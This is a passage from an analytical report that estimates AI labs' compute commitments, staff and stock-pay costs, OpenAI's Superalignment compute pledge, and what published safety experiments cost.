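The even schedule overstates the first year by a factor of four if the true growth rate is 30 percent, and by a factor of eleven if it is 50 percent. It may be right for a building lease, though, because American accounting rules generally require a company to record the same rent expense each year on an ordinary operating lease, even if the payments rise.

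Cancellation rights matter most in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe at most about $28 billion for October 2026 to June 2027, less than a quarter of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

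Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. They total $276.2 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The Broadcom leases are similarly hard to leave. Tully estimates that 70 percent of the main contracts by value are non-cancelable, close to the 68 percent in the table of contracts.

Anthropic describes $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as subject to termination rights it could already use, or to conditions its suppliers have yet to meet, such as raising money or getting permits. The rest is not necessarily firm. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the first twelve months, which would cover less than six weeks of SpaceXAI's full bill. Anthropic therefore seems to have left the SpaceXAI agreements out of the $213.8 billion, perhaps because it can't cancel them yet.

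Commitments are also a poor denominator for calculating safety's share of spending. If Anthropic spent $500 million a year on safety, that would be 1.3 percent of its yearly compute bill at the third-quarter rate but 0.06 percent of its commitments, which cover up to two decades of computing.

### OpenAI's announced deals

OpenAI planned to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, a small fraction of the $1.4 trillion in commitments it mentioned in 2025. The next table lists four of its largest cloud deals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Oracle contract in September 2025, and the companies announced the other three between March 2025 and February 2026.

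| Supplier | Total | Length | Even share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About five years, from 2027 | $60 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not announced | $35.7 billion, if seven years |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over seven years, $100 billion over eight | $17.9 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | About five years | $4.5 billion |

Spread evenly over their terms, the contracts add up to $118 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Most of the gap comes from Oracle's contract, which doesn't begin until 2027. Without it the total is $58 billion, and a gradual start to the Amazon and Microsoft contracts could easily account for the rest of the gap. The match is not strong evidence, however, because it depends on a guess that the Microsoft contract lasts seven years. If it lasts ten, the total without Oracle would be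 $47 billion.

OpenAI could spend $50 billion in 2026 and still reach its planned total of about $600 billion by 2030 if its spending grew 45 percent a year, to about $221 billion in 2030. Reaching the $856 billion in its July 2026 deck would require growth of about 65 percent a year, to $366 billion in 2030. Averaging these totals over the five years gives $120 billion or $171 billion a year, which would greatly overstate spending in 2026.

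### What suppliers' filings add

Public companies report remaining performance obligations, which are sales they have signed contracts for but not yet recorded as revenue. They must also disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, though they don't have to name the customer. Outsiders can sometimes use these disclosures to estimate what a lab has agreed to pay.

In January 2026, Microsoft reported $625 billion of remaining performance obligations to business customers and said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of them, or $281 billion. That is consistent with the $250 billion contract plus earlier agreements.

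The same disclosure is much less useful for estimating a year's spending. Microsoft expected to record about 25 percent of the $625 billion as revenue within twelve months. Applying that percentage to OpenAI's share gives $70 billion, more than OpenAI planned to spend with all its suppliers in 2026, so OpenAI's purchases must come later than those of Microsoft's other customers.

These obligations can also leave out most of a contract. A supplier generally counts only the period for which the customer can't leave without a substantial penalty. If the customer can end the contract on 90 days' notice, the supplier may count only about three months of sales, even if both sides expect the contract to last for years.

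Cape Fear Advisors found 999 filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, when Anthropic had filed nothing publicly. Most came from investment funds that held a stake in the company. Anthropic's suppliers varied widely in what they disclosed. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about financing its chips but called it only "a customer" in the matching filing, and CoreWeave announced an Anthropic deal reported at $6.8 billion without mentioning it in any filing.

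Some of this earlier evidence can be checked against Anthropic's prospectus. Press reports had put the Amazon deal near $100 billion, and the minimum in the prospectus is $110 billion. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. That looks much too high beside the prospectus figure of $114.5 billion over seven years, but Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

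The passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes lists payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or at most about $46 billion in total. The prospectus was accurate when it was published, but by October further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion.

Suppliers' figures are harder to interpret when the supplier is also an investor and a customer. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets computing capacity targets. Both also buy Anthropic's models.

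Suppose Amazon gives Anthropic $5 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue and Anthropic reports $5 billion of expenses. An analyst can count that $5 billion as a compute cost, because Anthropic did use that much computing. But Amazon's revenue doesn't show that Anthropic's customers can cover the bill, since Amazon supplied the money. Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales by June 2026, according to Kahn, so most of Anthropic's revenue depends on people continuing to use its models.

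OpenAI has similar ties. About half of its 2025 costs went to Microsoft, one of its investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, supplied about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

Broadcom will lend Anthropic the rent for its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest compounds rather than being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion of rent this way, it would owe $15.4 billion after five years. In the meantime, its cash burn would look low even though it was using the chips and owed more each year.

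### From gigawatts to dollars

Labs and their suppliers often announce computing deals in gigawatts of power, without a price. By Epoch AI's figures, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spreading the upfront cost over five years and adding the operating cost gives a rough conversion of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the figure calculated earlier, before interest and the owner's profit.

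A lab that rents has to cover those too. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts during 2025, and OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending comes to about $12.8 billion per gigawatt. That is 50% more than the owner's cost.

| Spending | Average capacity at $12.8 billion per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|
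| OpenAI's plan for 2026, $50 billion | 3.9 gigawatts |
| Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $39.4 billion a year | 3.1 gigawatts |
| Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months, $69.8 billion | 5.5 gigawatts |

These are rough estimates. OpenAI probably added much of its capacity late in 2025, which would make the true price per gigawatt higher and the capacities in the table lower. Anthropic also uses many chips designed by Google and Amazon, which may cost less to rent than Nvidia's. The figure for its compute and infrastructure spending may include other services.

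Adding the cost of building a data center to the rent for using it would count much of the same expense twice. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments covered about 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, building a gigawatt of capacity and operating it for eight years costs $45 billion. The $1.4 trillion therefore looks more like the full cost of the data centers, much of which OpenAI's partners would pay first, than the total of OpenAI's own yearly bills.

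Parekh multiplied Anthropic's 15 gigawatts of planned capacity by $50 billion per gigawatt to get a construction cost of $750 billion, then noted that Anthropic's draft prospectus contained roughly the same figure. This comparison can mislead because the prospectus figure was for rent and cloud services over many years. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, construction would cost $570 billion, and the two totals would no longer match.

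Other companies have paid nearly all of the construction cost so far. Anthropic's capital spending was $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside lenders are funding one part of Anthropic's expansion.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Anthropic's rent repays them, and Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on most of that protected debt. They charge 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't support and which ranks behind the rest for repayment.

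Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. They rent the buildings to Fluidstack, an operator that supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack defaults.

The two sets of loans give a partial check on the $38 billion estimate. The buildings come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt and the chips to at most $34.5 billion, for a total of up to $45 billion. The 1.43 gigawatts excludes power for cooling, which may explain part of the difference. The developers may also have put in their own money, which would make the true cost higher than the loans.

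These arrangements create another risk of double counting, because an analyst could add up three records of the same chips. The seller can record revenue when it delivers them, the leasing company records the debt that paid for them, and Anthropic records lease costs over five years.

Anthropic has also started to take on more of the construction cost. Tully reports that it will sometimes buy the chips and equip centers that other companies operate. Its capital spending would then rise sharply, and it would record the cost in its operating expenses as yearly depreciation instead of rent.

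## Staff costs at OpenAI and its rivals, from headcount and pay

Suppliers' filings help outsiders estimate what a lab pays for compute, but no supplier reports what the lab pays its staff. Analysts usually work it out from the number of employees and their pay:

Staff cost = average headcount × (cash pay + employer costs per person) + stock-based compensation for the period

Employer costs include payroll taxes, pensions and health insurance. Stock pay is a separate item because companies normally report it as one total.

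The formula has to use average headcount because labs grow quickly. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees that year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. If a lab grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people in a year by the same percentage each month, its average headcount is about 1,440. Multiplying a year's pay per employee by the year-end headcount would overstate the cost by 39 percent.

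Dividing a known total by a late headcount instead makes the figure per employee too low. The figure of £2.3 million per employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary uses its average of 110 staff in 2025. Ingham reports that OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London by April 2026, and dividing by that number would give £1.3 million.

Anthropic's revenue per employee has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the prospectus. That figure matches twelve months of revenue divided by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of that period. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If headcount grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 3,400 over the twelve months, which makes revenue per employee about $10.5 million.

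### How many people work at OpenAI

OpenAI's filed accounts give exact headcounts, but only for subsidiaries. For the whole company, outsiders rely on press reports and on trackers, firms that estimate headcounts mostly from online profiles such as LinkedIn pages.

Press figures for OpenAI's headcount are fairly consistent. Palazzolo and Muppidi's organization chart for The Information, *OpenAI*, put it at more than 3,000 in November 2025. Fortune (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of roughly 4,000 for 2025 and a March 2026 *Financial Times* report of about 4,500, with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Palazzolo's July 2026 update of the chart, also titled *OpenAI*, still gives roughly 4,500.

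Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the press figure. Part of the gap may exist because the press figure is old. If OpenAI was hiring steadily toward 8,000, it would have had about 5,700 employees by the end of June, and Revelio's count would still be about 75 percent higher.

Trackers can mistakenly count contractors, former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and people who list the company without working there. They can also confuse one legal entity with another. Revelio Labs lists its 10,021 people under OpenAI's nonprofit, which had two employees in 2023, and classifies the nonprofit as a financial services company. Revelio's *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* lists another 464 people under one of OpenAI's operating companies.

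At least one tracker gives a lower number. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) counted 2,659 employees in July 2025, which fits the press reports. But the same page lists 5,012 employees in New York alone, more than its total for the whole company.

The press figures are the better choice for estimating costs, although several outlets may be relying on the same few insiders.

### What each pay source leaves out

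Outsiders can find pay data in several places, and most of them cover only part of what a lab pays.

| Source | What it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Salary ranges in job advertisements | Base pay for open positions | Too low, because they leave out stock and usually bonuses |
| US visa filings | Base wages offered to foreign workers whom the company sponsors | Too low for the same reason, and mostly technical jobs |
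| Levels.fyi, a pay comparison site | Packages that employees report themselves | Small sample, mostly engineers, with stock values that may be old |
| Reported stock expense | Stock pay for the whole company | Leaves out cash, and the average hides large differences |
| Press reports of job offers | Packages large enough to make news | Far too high for typical staff |

Trackers' pay estimates can be even further off. Revelio gives an average salary of $75,500 for the OpenAI operating company, but OpenAI's British staff earned an average of about £794,000 in wages alone (roughly $1.05 million at $1.32 to the pound).

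The largest offers came in 2025, when Meta was recruiting researchers for its new Superintelligence Labs. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers have little effect on a lab's average pay. If ten people in a staff of 3,000 earn $25 million a year and everyone else earns $1 million, the average is $1.08 million. An analyst who treated the ten packages as typical would estimate total pay at $75 billion, more than twice OpenAI's total costs for 2025.

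In the contest for talent, labs probably spent more on keeping existing staff than on recruiting new ones. In August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to some of its research and engineering staff, in some cases several million dollars each, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by CTech. Giving 1,000 people $1 million each would cost $1 billion, the same as ten signing bonuses of $100 million.

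Benchmarks from older technology companies don't help estimate OpenAI's stock pay either. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reports that stock pay averaged about 6 percent of revenue at 18 technology companies, compared with 46.2 percent at OpenAI. Applying the 6 percent to OpenAI's 2025 revenue would give about $0.8 billion of stock pay, while the reported amount is about $6 billion.

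### Pay per employee at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus gives company-wide pay totals, so outsiders can calculate the cost per employee without job advertisements or surveys. Personnel expenses rose by 486 percent to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, which means they were about $0.54 billion a year earlier. Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the rise to stock pay and $510 million to cash pay, so personnel expenses include stock. The remaining $0.2 billion is probably payroll taxes, benefits and similar costs.

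The next table assumes that Anthropic's headcount grew at a steady percentage rate from the end of 2024 to September 2026. The amounts per person are annual rates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 1,200 | 3,300 |
| Cash pay and employer costs per person | $410,000 | $580,000 |
| Stock pay per person | $470,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Total per person | $880,000 | $1,930,000 |

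If Anthropic instead hired the same number of people every month, its headcount averaged about 4,050 in the first half of 2026, and the total falls to $1.55 million per person. In both cases, stock pay per person roughly tripled over the year.

### OpenAI's staff cost in 2025

The latest full year with usable data for OpenAI is 2025. If its headcount grew at a steady percentage rate from 770 in late 2023 to 4,000 at the end of 2025, it had about 1,800 employees at the start of that year. Starting from 1,800, its average headcount for 2025 was about 2,400 if it ended the year with 3,000 employees, and 2,900 if it ended with 4,000.

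The low estimate below uses Anthropic's pay per person in the first half of 2025, and the high estimate uses wages and share awards at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 2,400 | 2,900 |
| Cash pay and employer costs per person | $410,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Stock pay per person | $470,000 | $2,020,000 |
| Total cash cost | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
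| Total stock pay | $1.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Staff cost | $2.1 billion | $8.9 billion |

The high estimate is more than four times the low one, but OpenAI's reported stock pay rules out most of the range. The *Journal*'s average stock pay of $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees comes to $6 billion, as does 46.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Stock pay is less than a fifth of that amount in the low estimate and close to it in the high one. Using $6 billion of stock pay in both columns gives a staff cost of $7 billion to $9 billion.

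The $1.5 million average understates what OpenAI paid in stock for a full year of work, because many of the 4,000 people joined partway through 2025. Dividing $6 billion among 2,400 to 2,900 people gives $2.1 million to $2.5 million each. That is close to the $2.0 million at the British subsidiary, but the two figures may not be independent. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary records a share of the group's stock expense, calculated by "a reasonable allocation", and the British one may do the same.

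British wages may also not be typical of the whole company. They may include some of the August bonuses, and the subsidiary has sales staff as well as researchers. After its wages and share awards, only £2.7 million of the £258 million is left for pensions and everything else. Employers' National Insurance, the British payroll tax, would normally be about £13 million on wages of that size, so the reported wages may already include it.

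OpenAI's cash spending gives a rough upper limit for cash pay. Judging by its revenue and cash burn, the company spent about $21 billion in cash in 2025, of which $16 billion reportedly went to cloud computing. That leaves $5 billion for cash pay, advertising, data and offices. Cash pay of $3 billion would fit, but would leave only $2 billion for the rest. Revelio's headcounts imply an average of about 6,100 employees in 2025, who would have cost $6.4 billion at British wages, more than the $5 billion available. The limit could be higher, because Microsoft's computing credits may have covered part of the cloud bill.

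The audited accounts that Zitron saw provide another check, showing that OpenAI's costs other than its Microsoft bill were $16.8 billion. Staff costs of $7 billion to $9 billion would be roughly half of that, and the rest would have to cover other computing suppliers, data, advertising and overheads.

### Why stock pay is so uncertain

Stock makes up at least two thirds of the $7 billion to $9 billion. According to Quartz, the $6 billion figure comes from financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors, not from audited accounts.

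Even an audited stock expense can differ greatly from what employees receive. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million of shares that vest (become the researcher's property) in equal parts over four years. The lab normally records an expense of $1 million each year, based on the shares' value when it granted them. If the shares triple in value in the first year, the researcher has earned $3 million of stock, but the expense is still $1 million.

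Under US rules, however, a company generally keeps revaluing awards classed as liabilities until it settles them. In the example, the first year's expense would then be $3 million. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 class staff awards as liabilities, so OpenAI's stock expense could rise with its valuation even if it granted no new awards. OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization may have changed how it accounts for them.

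One year's accounts can also include stock that employees earned over several years, because a company normally records the expense for past work all at once when a performance condition on the awards becomes likely to be met. OpenAI Ireland recorded no stock expense for 2023 because it thought the condition on its awards was unlikely to be met. At the end of 2024 it had a liability of €71,231 for staff awards, an average of about €4,200 for each of its 17 employees.

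OpenAI also has to estimate the price of its shares, since they don't trade on a public market. Its Irish directors call that valuation a critical accounting estimate.

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025) reports that OpenAI has removed its vesting cliff, the initial period in which an employee who leaves gets no shares. A company with a cliff can reverse the stock expense for people who leave early, so removing it makes turnover more costly. The report also says OpenAI expected stock costs to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, which implies $9 billion for 2026. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter and a weak source, but the forecast is in line with OpenAI's $2.6 billion of stock pay in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $10.4 billion.

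Employees who sell shares are usually cashing in past pay, which is easy to mistake for new pay. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to Sacra. That is more than twice its stock expense for the first half of the year, but employees had earned those shares over several years. When investors buy the shares, the lab generally pays nothing. If the lab buys them, it uses cash but usually records no new expense, unless it pays more than the shares are worth.

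Cash burn leaves out stock pay, which The Information listed among OpenAI's largest non-cash expenses in the first half of 2025. An analyst who used cash burn to estimate OpenAI's budget would therefore miss most of what it paid its staff. Cash burn does include payroll taxes on stock, because the company pays them in cash.

### Staff costs compared with other spending

Epoch AI took staff costs for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents the two companies published when they listed their shares. The next table compares these costs with Anthropic's filed figure and the estimate for OpenAI. All four figures include stock pay.

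| Lab and period | Staff cost | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (estimate) | $7–9 billion | 21–27% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.15 billion | 19% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | 23% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | 15% |

OpenAI spent at least 48 times as much per year on staff as Z.ai, but staff made up a similar share of both labs' expenses. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of individual models, including GPT-4, but they leave out the compute used to serve customers.

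Epoch AI's only figure covering Anthropic's staff costs in 2025 is its $2.9 billion remainder, which also includes other costs. The prospectus suggests that staff cost much less than that. If personnel expenses grew at a steady rate from $0.54 billion in the first half of 2025 to $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, they were about $1.3 billion in the second half of 2025. Staff would then have cost about $1.8 billion in 2025, roughly a seventh of the $12.65 billion in expenses that the prospectus gives for that year.

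With stock left out, cash pay and employer costs would make up only 4 to 11 percent of OpenAI's remaining expenses in 2025, and about 6 percent of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

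## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and the cost of published safety experiments

Estimates of a lab's staff and compute costs don't show how much of that spending went to safety, but OpenAI once promised a specific share in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

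The announcement opens with a slightly different version of the pledge, which sets a four-year deadline for solving the problem but gives no period for using the compute. Both versions promise 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of the compute it acquired later, which has been many times larger.

### A fixed amount at a growing company

OpenAI never explained to the team how it would count the 20 percent, according to a person quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The pledge might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

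The table below works out all three schedules. It assumes that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provided 100 units of work a year, that OpenAI used exactly that much in the first year, and that its yearly compute then tripled each year. Tripling is an assumption, but the power of OpenAI's data centers grew at about that rate in 2025. For the most generous schedule, the formula is:

Safety's share in year n = 20% ÷ 3^(n − 1)

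| Year after the pledge | OpenAI's compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year | Share at 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Under even the most generous schedule, safety gets 2 percent of OpenAI's compute over the four years. If compute also grew steadily during the first year, every percentage would be about 45 percent lower. The percentages would be higher if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, because the pledge would then be 20 percent of a larger amount.

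The compute OpenAI pledged cost roughly $450 million a year, if its 2024 compute bill of about $6.8 billion was three times the yearly rate in mid-2023. Under that assumption, all the compute OpenAI had at the time of the pledge cost about $2.3 billion a year, and the pledge covered a fifth of it. The $450 million would be 0.9 percent of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

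### What the Superalignment team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings. According to these people, the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

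Kahn's sources were anonymous and close to a team that had lost an argument over resources. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

A later *New Yorker* investigation found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled steadily from the $2.3 billion rate, it totaled about $4 billion in the year after the pledge, and the team's share would have been roughly $40 million to $80 million. The true figure was probably lower, since old chips are cheaper.

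That is far below $450 million a year, but more than the delayed schedule would have required in its first year. So whether OpenAI was already behind depends on the schedule, which it never specified. Under the delayed schedule, most of the compute would also have been left for the team to use in the fourth year, but the team lasted less than a year.

OpenAI broke up the team, then about 25 people, after Leike and Sutskever left. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold it into broader research efforts. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it preferred this to keeping the researchers separate. The change made the pledge harder to check, because OpenAI no longer had a single team whose compute could be compared with the promise.

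Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company's safety work would have to "match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical ways to make future models safe.

That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing it was dedicating to safety research. According to NDTV, OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise of 20 percent over multiple years. On August 1, 2024, Altman wrote that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company" and amounted to at least 20 percent of "the computing resources".

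Altman's 2024 version is easier to meet in one respect, because it covers more kinds of work. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and under the 2024 wording it could count both. But Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, his version would require about $10 billion of safety compute in 2026, 22 times the $450 million estimate for the original pledge.

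The pledge's original four-year period ends in July 2027. OpenAI could still meet the delayed schedule by then at little cost relative to its current spending, but outsiders would need its internal records to confirm that it had.

### Pricing the experiments a lab publishes

Outsiders can also start from the research itself. They list the safety papers a lab published in a year, estimate what the experiments in each one cost, and add up the results:

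Cost of a paper = chip-hours × price per chip-hour + cost of using existing models

Some papers state their cost. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did safety research on their own. They worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings.

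Two human researchers had spent seven days on the same problem, using methods from earlier papers, and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. After another five days, the agents had closed 97 percent of it. The agents' 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000 in model usage and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The experiment was cheap partly because the agents trained models that were tiny by frontier standards, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each training run took less than two hours. When Anthropic tried the agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

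The $18,000 covers only one team's 800 hours. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without giving them different starting points, and they mention many development runs. If the second team cost as much as the first, the two together cost $36,000, not counting the development runs. The human work would have cost another $16,800 if two people worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study.

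### An interpretability study

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a model's internal signals into simpler parts that people may be able to understand. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) released more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

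They gave the compute as over 20 percent of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The rule used earlier for Llama 3.1 converts that to a number of operations, and the GPT-4 method converts the operations to dollars. The table is based on H100 chips at 30 percent utilization and $2 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training | 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens | 3.15 × 10²³ operations |
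| Gemma Scope | 20 percent of that | 6.3 × 10²² operations |
| Chip-hours | 6.3 × 10²² ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 3,600) | 59,000 |
| Cost | 59,000 × $2 | $118,000 |

A second comparison supports the number of operations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute at about 15 percent of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has about 9 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, so by the same rule, 15 percent of its training compute is 6.5 × 10²² operations.

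The price is less certain, because DeepMind trained most of the autoencoders on an old version of Google's own chips. In one example, Lieberum and colleagues reached about 51 percent utilization. At that utilization, the H100s would cost only $70,000.

Storage could have cost more than the chips. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of the models' internal signals to disk. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of it would cost $450,000 a month. Google surely pays less than that for its own disks, but an estimate based only on chip-hours would omit storage.

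The successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covered a newer family of models and added tools that follow a computation across several layers, which are much more expensive to train. Google DeepMind (2025) said the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, almost five times as much as the first. If compute grew in proportion, it cost about $580,000, but that is only a guess because researchers can train many tools on the same stored data.

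### A large evaluation effort

The third example involves far more testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and for each one they trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 chip.

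A separate program scored the results on three to five safety tests and three tests of general ability. If it applied every test to every method, it produced roughly 10,000 to 13,000 test results. The best methods then went through automated red-teaming, in which a program creates adversarial situations to provoke bad behavior.

The table lists costs for the parts that Chen and colleagues describe in enough detail. The rates of about $4 an hour for each agent's model usage and $150 an hour for human researchers are theirs, while the rate of $3 an hour for an H200 is an assumption. The agents' time in the main experiments and the researchers' time are upper limits.

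| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small models | 1,601 × 0.5 hours × $3 | $2,400 |
| Agents in the main experiments | 5 agents × 10 behaviors × 48 hours × $4 | $9,600 |
| Agents working on two larger open models | 24 agents × 168 hours × $4 | $16,100 |
| People who proposed rival methods | 28 people × 8 hours × $150 | $33,600 |
| Total | | $61,700 |

More than half of this total is human labor. Model usage and chips come to about $28,000, excluding the chips for the two larger models, the cost of scoring, and 30 extra runs that started from human ideas.

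It also leaves out what was probably the most expensive part, in which an agent took about 60 hours to test more than 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model. Outsiders can't price this because they don't know the model's size or how many chips each test used. The $4 an hour is not comparable with the $22 in the April study, because the $22 included the cost of training models.

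### From single papers to a year's total

Suppose a lab publishes 95 safety papers in a year. Most use small open models, a few resemble Gemma Scope, and five involve training a model close to the frontier. The prices of the first two kinds come from the examples above, while the price of the third is an assumption.

| Kind of paper | Number | Compute cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on small open models | 80 | $25,000 | $2.0 million |
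| Large interpretability projects | 10 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| Experiments on near-frontier models | 5 | $1 million | $5.0 million |
| All | 95 | | $8.2 million |

Five papers account for 61 percent of the total, and their estimated cost has the least evidence behind it. If each cost $10 million, the total would be $53 million. Counting the other 90 papers more carefully would barely improve the estimate.

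The $8.2 million is 0.2 percent of the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on research compute in 2025, far below the 6 percent that Anthropic has measured as safety's share. Unpublished work could account for much of the gap. Wen and colleagues note that researchers usually publish only their successful results and leave out promising ideas that failed.

An estimate based on a paper's main results can miss much of what the research cost. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), another interpretability study, gives an unusually detailed list of costs, which includes about 900 to 1,000 H200-hours, worth roughly $3,000 at $3 an hour. About a quarter of those hours went to evaluation, which an estimate of training costs alone would miss. Training and tuning on a single layer of one model took about 300 hours, the equivalent of 100 typical three-hour runs. Even this list is incomplete,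 because its 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude cover only the configurations with results in the paper.

No established multiplier accounts for failed and unpublished safety experiments. The nearest evidence comes from model development, where three companies' research compute cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as the final runs of their released models. Applying those ratios would raise $8.2 million to between $36 million and $85 million, or about 1 to 2 percent of $4.1 billion. But unlike a final training run, a safety paper already includes many experiments, so the right multiplier could be much smaller.

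### Biases in the prices

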